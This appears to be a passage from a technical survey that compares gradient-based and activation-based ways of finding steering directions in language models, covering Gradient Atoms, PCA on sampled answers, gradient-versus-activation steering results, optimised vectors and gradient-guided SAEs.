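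A language model that generates one word at a time also has no equivalent of the one-step estimate of the whole picture. The loss scores each word given the earlier words in the answer. If a story has already introduced a pirate, the model gives "ship" a high probability, and that word adds almost nothing to the gradient. Most of the gradient then comes from the few words where the answers differ, which may be the opening phrases. A masked diffusion language model would allow a closer copy of the image method, because it predicts all the masked words in a single pass.

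### Decomposing many answers to one prompt

In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) run a similar experiment, but with PCA on activations instead of gradients. For each of 20 prompts, they sampled 30 answers at a raised temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. They averaged the second-to-last layer's activations over the words of each answer and kept the first two principal components. They steered the model both ways along each component, and a Llama model described the difference between the two texts in one word, such as "Formality".

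To check the labels, eight people listed the style controls they wanted for each prompt. A label counted as a match if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with one of their requests, a threshold at which "Snarkiness" matches "Sarcasm". In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the labels matched. The labels covered 43.6% of each person's requests, and the most they could have covered with only two components per prompt was about 51.7%. People also rated how well the steered texts fitted the labels, and 75.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

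PCA on embeddings of the answers' text, rather than the model's activations, matched only 38.4% of the time, and its components mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. The activations therefore added information, at least in Qwen. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, however, PCA on the activations matched 35.3% of the time, no better than the text embeddings in Qwen. DeepSeek's leading components mostly reflected variation in layout, as expected when meaningless differences have the largest variance. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that the model's training for strict formatting is responsible, and that style may lie in later components, which they did not examine.

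The experiment supports looking for variation within one prompt, but it gives little evidence of how well the directions steer. Mallavarapu and Gu used a single strength and did not measure whether a stronger push produces more of the attribute. In their preliminary tests, directions from contrasting examples had stronger effects. The matching test also lacks a baseline of labels guessed without the model. "Formality" is a natural request for many prompts, so a fixed list of common style words might match fairly often.

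### Gradient Atoms

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) decomposes gradients taken with respect to a language model's weights. Each gradient comes from one training example and shows how to change the weights so that the model predicts that example's answer better. Examples that need the same skill should produce similar gradients, so a recurring direction may correspond to a behaviour the model learned in training.

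Rosser started from a version of Gemma-3 4B fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, for tasks such as arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, code and creative writing. The fine-tuning trained only low-rank adapters, which had 2.2 million weights spread over 136 parts of the network. Rosser calculated one gradient for each of the 5,000 examples.

The model is far more sensitive to some weight changes than to others, and those few would dominate any decomposition of the raw gradients. Rosser therefore preconditioned the gradients with EKFAC, an approximation of the Fisher information matrix for the weights. In each of the 136 parts, the method keeps the gradient's coordinates along the top 50 eigenvectors and divides each one by the square root of its eigenvalue. Rosser then scales the resulting 6,800 numbers per example to length 1. The preconditioning has much the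 same purpose as the whitening that Shabalin and colleagues applied to Flux's activations.

Sparse dictionary learning then rewrites each gradient as a weighted sum of a few entries, which Rosser calls atoms, from a dictionary of 500. The sparsity penalty needed tuning. With a penalty of 0.1, the typical atom was active for about 100 examples. With 0.01 it was active for about 2,500, half the collection, and with 1.0 every coefficient was zero.

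Rosser measured each atom's coherence by averaging the cosine similarities between the original gradients of the 20 examples that used it most. Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and 5 were above 0.5. Those five covered short factual questions, grammar editing, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. The coherent atoms represented kinds of task rather than subjects such as science or history. Several tasks had more than one atom, which resembles feature splitting in SAEs. Among the top 50 atoms, three represent grammar correction and five represent code generation. Rosser describes most of the other 457 atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures.

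Rosser converted five atoms back into changes to the adapter weights and added them at five strengths in both directions. Rosser tested each atom on 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour, and detected the behaviour with simple text patterns, such as at least two lines that start with a bullet.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Without steering | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
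| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is impressive for a direction that nobody specifically searched for. The rises of 1 and 5 points could easily be chance, because a rate near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and each figure in the last two columns is the best of ten settings on those same questions.

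Suppression is also ambiguous because a model whose text has broken down stops writing lists and yes/no answers too. Rosser notes that the model lost coherence at high strengths of the yes/no atom, and that it replied only "Okay." after requests for missing input were suppressed. The experiment did not test a random weight change of the same size, which would show how much of the suppression is general damage. An atom's coherence was also a poor guide to how well it steered, since the atom with the strongest upward effect had a coherence barely above 0.1.

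Rosser calls ELROND the philosophically closest work to Gradient Atoms, and the two methods share their last step. But ELROND's gradients come from pictures generated from one prompt, while those in Gradient Atoms come from thousands of different tasks. Gradient Atoms can therefore show that a model has learned to write bulleted lists, but not how its stories about a dragon tend to differ. It also needs the training data, or at least a collection of examples with answers, whereas ELROND uses only the model's own output. The weight changes in Gradient Atoms act at every position, as SliderSpace's adapters do, so a user cannot steer a single word of the prompt with them.

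Calculating the gradients took 170 seconds on eight GPUs, and the remaining steps took about 25 minutes on CPUs. These times exclude the EKFAC factors, which Rosser calculated separately.

### Gradients steer, activations detect

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) tests whether gradients are a better source of directions than activations when the concept is known in advance. The experiment covers 15 tasks and ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Each example compares two possible next words in the same context, such as "she" and "he" after a sentence about Carl. Other tasks concern a city's country, the emotion of a word, or a value the model has to look up in a short list.

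They collected three kinds of vectors for each pair of words:

- Activation values, which the model produces after reading the word.
- Activation gradients, which show how the loss for the word changes with the activation just before it.
- Parameter gradients, which show how the same loss changes with the weights.

For each kind, one method averages the differences between the two words. The other trains a small network that compresses each vector into a single number and uses that number to predict the difference. This gives six methods, and a pretrained SAE served as a reference.

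The detection score is the worst result on several criteria, such as telling the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. The intervention score is the average change in the probability of the intended word when steering strengthens or weakens the concept. Drechsel and Herbold chose the strengths on separate data and rejected any that reduced a measure of general language ability by more than 1%. Averaging their scores over the five models and eight tasks for which they also tested other supervised methods gives this comparison, on a scale of 0 to 100:

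| Source of the direction | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in activation values | 93.8 | 5.5 |
| Average difference in activation gradients | 87.7 | 12.5 |
| Average difference in parameter gradients | 87.3 | 14.1 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 95.5 | 3.5 |
| ReFT-r1 | 56.3 | 12.5 |
| SAE feature | 80.9 | 5.4 |

An intervention score of 12.5 means that steering shifts the probability of the intended word by 12.5 percentage points on average. Over the full set, activation values were best for detection and parameter gradients were best for steering. Activation gradients steered about twice as well as activation values, and since both methods add a vector to the same activations, this gain doesn't depend on changing the weights. The small trained network was usually worse at detection than the simple average and not consistently better at steering.

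The activation-gradient directions need to be added at a well-chosen layer. When Drechsel and Herbold added them at all layers at once, they lost most of their advantage over activation values.

Part of the gap comes from the token position at which the vectors are computed. The context before "she" or "he" is the same, so the activations differ only after the word. Steering has to act earlier, before the model chooses the word. A gradient can be computed at that earlier position because the candidate word enters through the loss. To test the effect of position on SAEs, Drechsel and Herbold selected features from the activations just before the word. The average intervention score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 but remained far below the scores of the gradient methods.

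### Why the gradient gives a good steering direction

The last layer shows the rest of the explanation. Let h now be the final activation at the latest position, and let u_w be the output vector for word w, a row of the matrix that converts activations into scores. Ignoring the normalisation that models apply to h first, the score for w is u_w · h, and the loss if w comes next is

L_w = −u_w · h + log Σ exp(u_v · h)

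where the sum runs over all words v. Its gradient is

∇L_w = ū − u_w, with ū = Σ p_v u_v

The vector ū is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. It depends on the prompt but is the same for "she" and "he", so it cancels in the difference:

∇L_she − ∇L_he = u_he − u_she

For any prompt, the difference between the two gradients equals the difference between the two output vectors, so averaging over many examples gives the same result as using one.

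Moving against this difference means adding a multiple of u_she − u_he to h. The score for "she" minus the score for "he" is the dot product of h with that vector, so no other push of equal length raises this gap more. Suppose u_she − u_he is (0, 3). A push of length 0.5 along it raises the gap by 1.5 and multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by about 4.5. A push of the same length whose cosine similarity with u_she − u_he is 0.2 raises the gap by 0.3 and multiplies the odds by about 1.35.

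A cosine of 0.2 is realistic. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses differences in average activations to steer which software tool a model calls. The cosine similarity between these directions and the difference between the tools' output vectors was 0.12 to 0.24 in instruction-tuned models and 0.07 to 0.12 in base models, compared with 0.013 for random directions. Keeping only the part of each direction along the target tool's output vector, scaled to a matched size, still steered the models successfully. A low cosine matters less at earlier layers, because later layers can turn other parts of the vector into a change of score.

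The same formula suggests why gradients detect less well than activations. For one text, the gradient is ū − u_she, and ū does not cancel because there is no second word to subtract. If the model already gave "she" a probability near 1, ū is close to u_she, so the gradient is close to zero and its direction depends on which other words still had some probability. The activation after the word, by contrast, contains the word itself.

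However, the last-layer result does not explain the largest gains, because it assumes the same pair of words in every example, such as "she" and "he". In one task, the model is given a prompt such as "k1 = red; k2 = blue; k1 =", where the correct continuation is "red", and the values change from example to example. In another, it has to choose between two people's names, which also change. The differences between output vectors then point in many directions and should largely average out. Yet these two tasks account for about two thirds of the advantage of activation gradients over activation values in the table above. On the value task, the average intervention score rose from 6.3 to 27.0.

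Earlier layers must therefore matter. At layer ℓ, the gradient difference is J_ℓᵀ(u_he − u_she), where J_ℓ is the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the last layer. This difference depends on the prompt, since the model processes the list differently each time, but some part of it must be common to all the examples. The common part is plausibly a direction that makes the model rely more on the entry it was asked to look up, whatever its value. Steering does not always work when the words vary between examples, though. It had almost no effect on a task about the language of a sentence, where the alternative to each word was its translation.

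The gradients also depend only on the first token of each word. Tools called "get_weather" and "get_news" can share a first token. If they do, the difference between their output vectors is zero and the last-layer direction vanishes. The test also favours gradients because it scores the probability of the next word, the same quantity the gradient's loss measures. Drechsel and Herbold did not evaluate longer texts, whereas AxBench had a judge rate whole answers.

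### Vectors found by optimisation

A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, so another approach takes many gradient steps. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) optimises a vector until a language model given that vector writes a chosen text word for word when always picking the most likely next word. Subtracting the average vector for negative texts from the average for positive texts gives a vector that can steer the model towards positive sentiment. Optimising a vector for each of many answers to one prompt would give a set of vectors to decompose without relying on a single gradient. Each would need its own full optimisation, though, and a vector that reproduces a text exactly also encodes its incidental wording.

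Optimisation can also work without a target text. Mack, Panickssery and Turner search for changes to a model's internal representations without choosing a behaviour beforehand. Mallavarapu and Gu describe the method as learning low-rank adapters that bring out interpretable behaviours the model doesn't normally show. The approach is related to the Jacobian methods for images, because the small push of a given length that most changes a later activation is along the first right singular vector of the Jacobian between the two layers. Longer pushes can reach behaviours that this linear calculation misses, which is a reason to optimise.

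*I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a 2024 follow-up, starts with one optimised vector and searches for others perpendicular to it that have a similar effect. In a single model, the search produced more than 800 perpendicular vectors that made the model write code.

Finding that two directions are perpendicular doesn't show that they do different things, although methods such as PCA treat them as separate behaviours. A linear calculation shows how 800 mutually perpendicular vectors could all make a model write code. Suppose one direction w produces code, and each of the 800 vectors has an equal share of w. The squares of their cosine similarities with w can add up to at most 1, so each similarity is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Each vector would have to be about 28 times as long as one along w to have the same effect. If pushes that long do little other damage, all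 800 would work. Alternatively, the later layers may respond in a strongly nonlinear way, so that many different pushes lead to the same behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders that use gradients

Some SAE methods for language models have "gradient" in their names but do not decompose gradients. According to Rosser, g-SAEs and GradSAE use gradients to improve feature selection but still decompose activations. Drechsel and Herbold write that GradSAE uses gradients only to rank features by their estimated influence on the output. This ranking addresses a problem that Arad and colleagues found, where a feature responds to a concept without producing it. But the dictionary can still contain only what varies among the activations.

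Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, use gradients at a different point, while the model is answering. They train SAEs on query activations, the vectors with which each attention head decides which earlier words to read from. For each class of labelled examples, such as safe, short and long routes through a maze, they average the SAE's feature activations to get a prototype c_k. To steer an answer, they encode it as a list of feature activations z, increase the probability of the target class T by gradient steps, and decode the result. The probability of class k falls with the squared distance between z and c_k:

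P_k = exp(−‖z − c_k‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − c_j‖²)

The gradient of log P_T is simple, because the terms in z cancel:

∇ log P_T = 2(c_T − Σ P_k c_k)

With two classes, this equals 2(1 − P_T)(c_T − c_other). Every step is along the difference between the two class averages in the SAE's feature space, as in the difference-in-means method, but the steps shrink as the answer approaches the target. With more classes, the direction changes too, because the nearest rival class has the most weight. The direction still comes from labelled activations, so the method can't discover a kind of variation that nobody has labelled.

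Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also found that changing the queries at layer 17 disturbed later layers' activations one to two orders of magnitude less than changing the residual stream. At similar task success rates, it also shifted next-word probabilities less. An attention query affects only which words the model attends to, while an addition to the residual stream directly alters everything the later layers receive.
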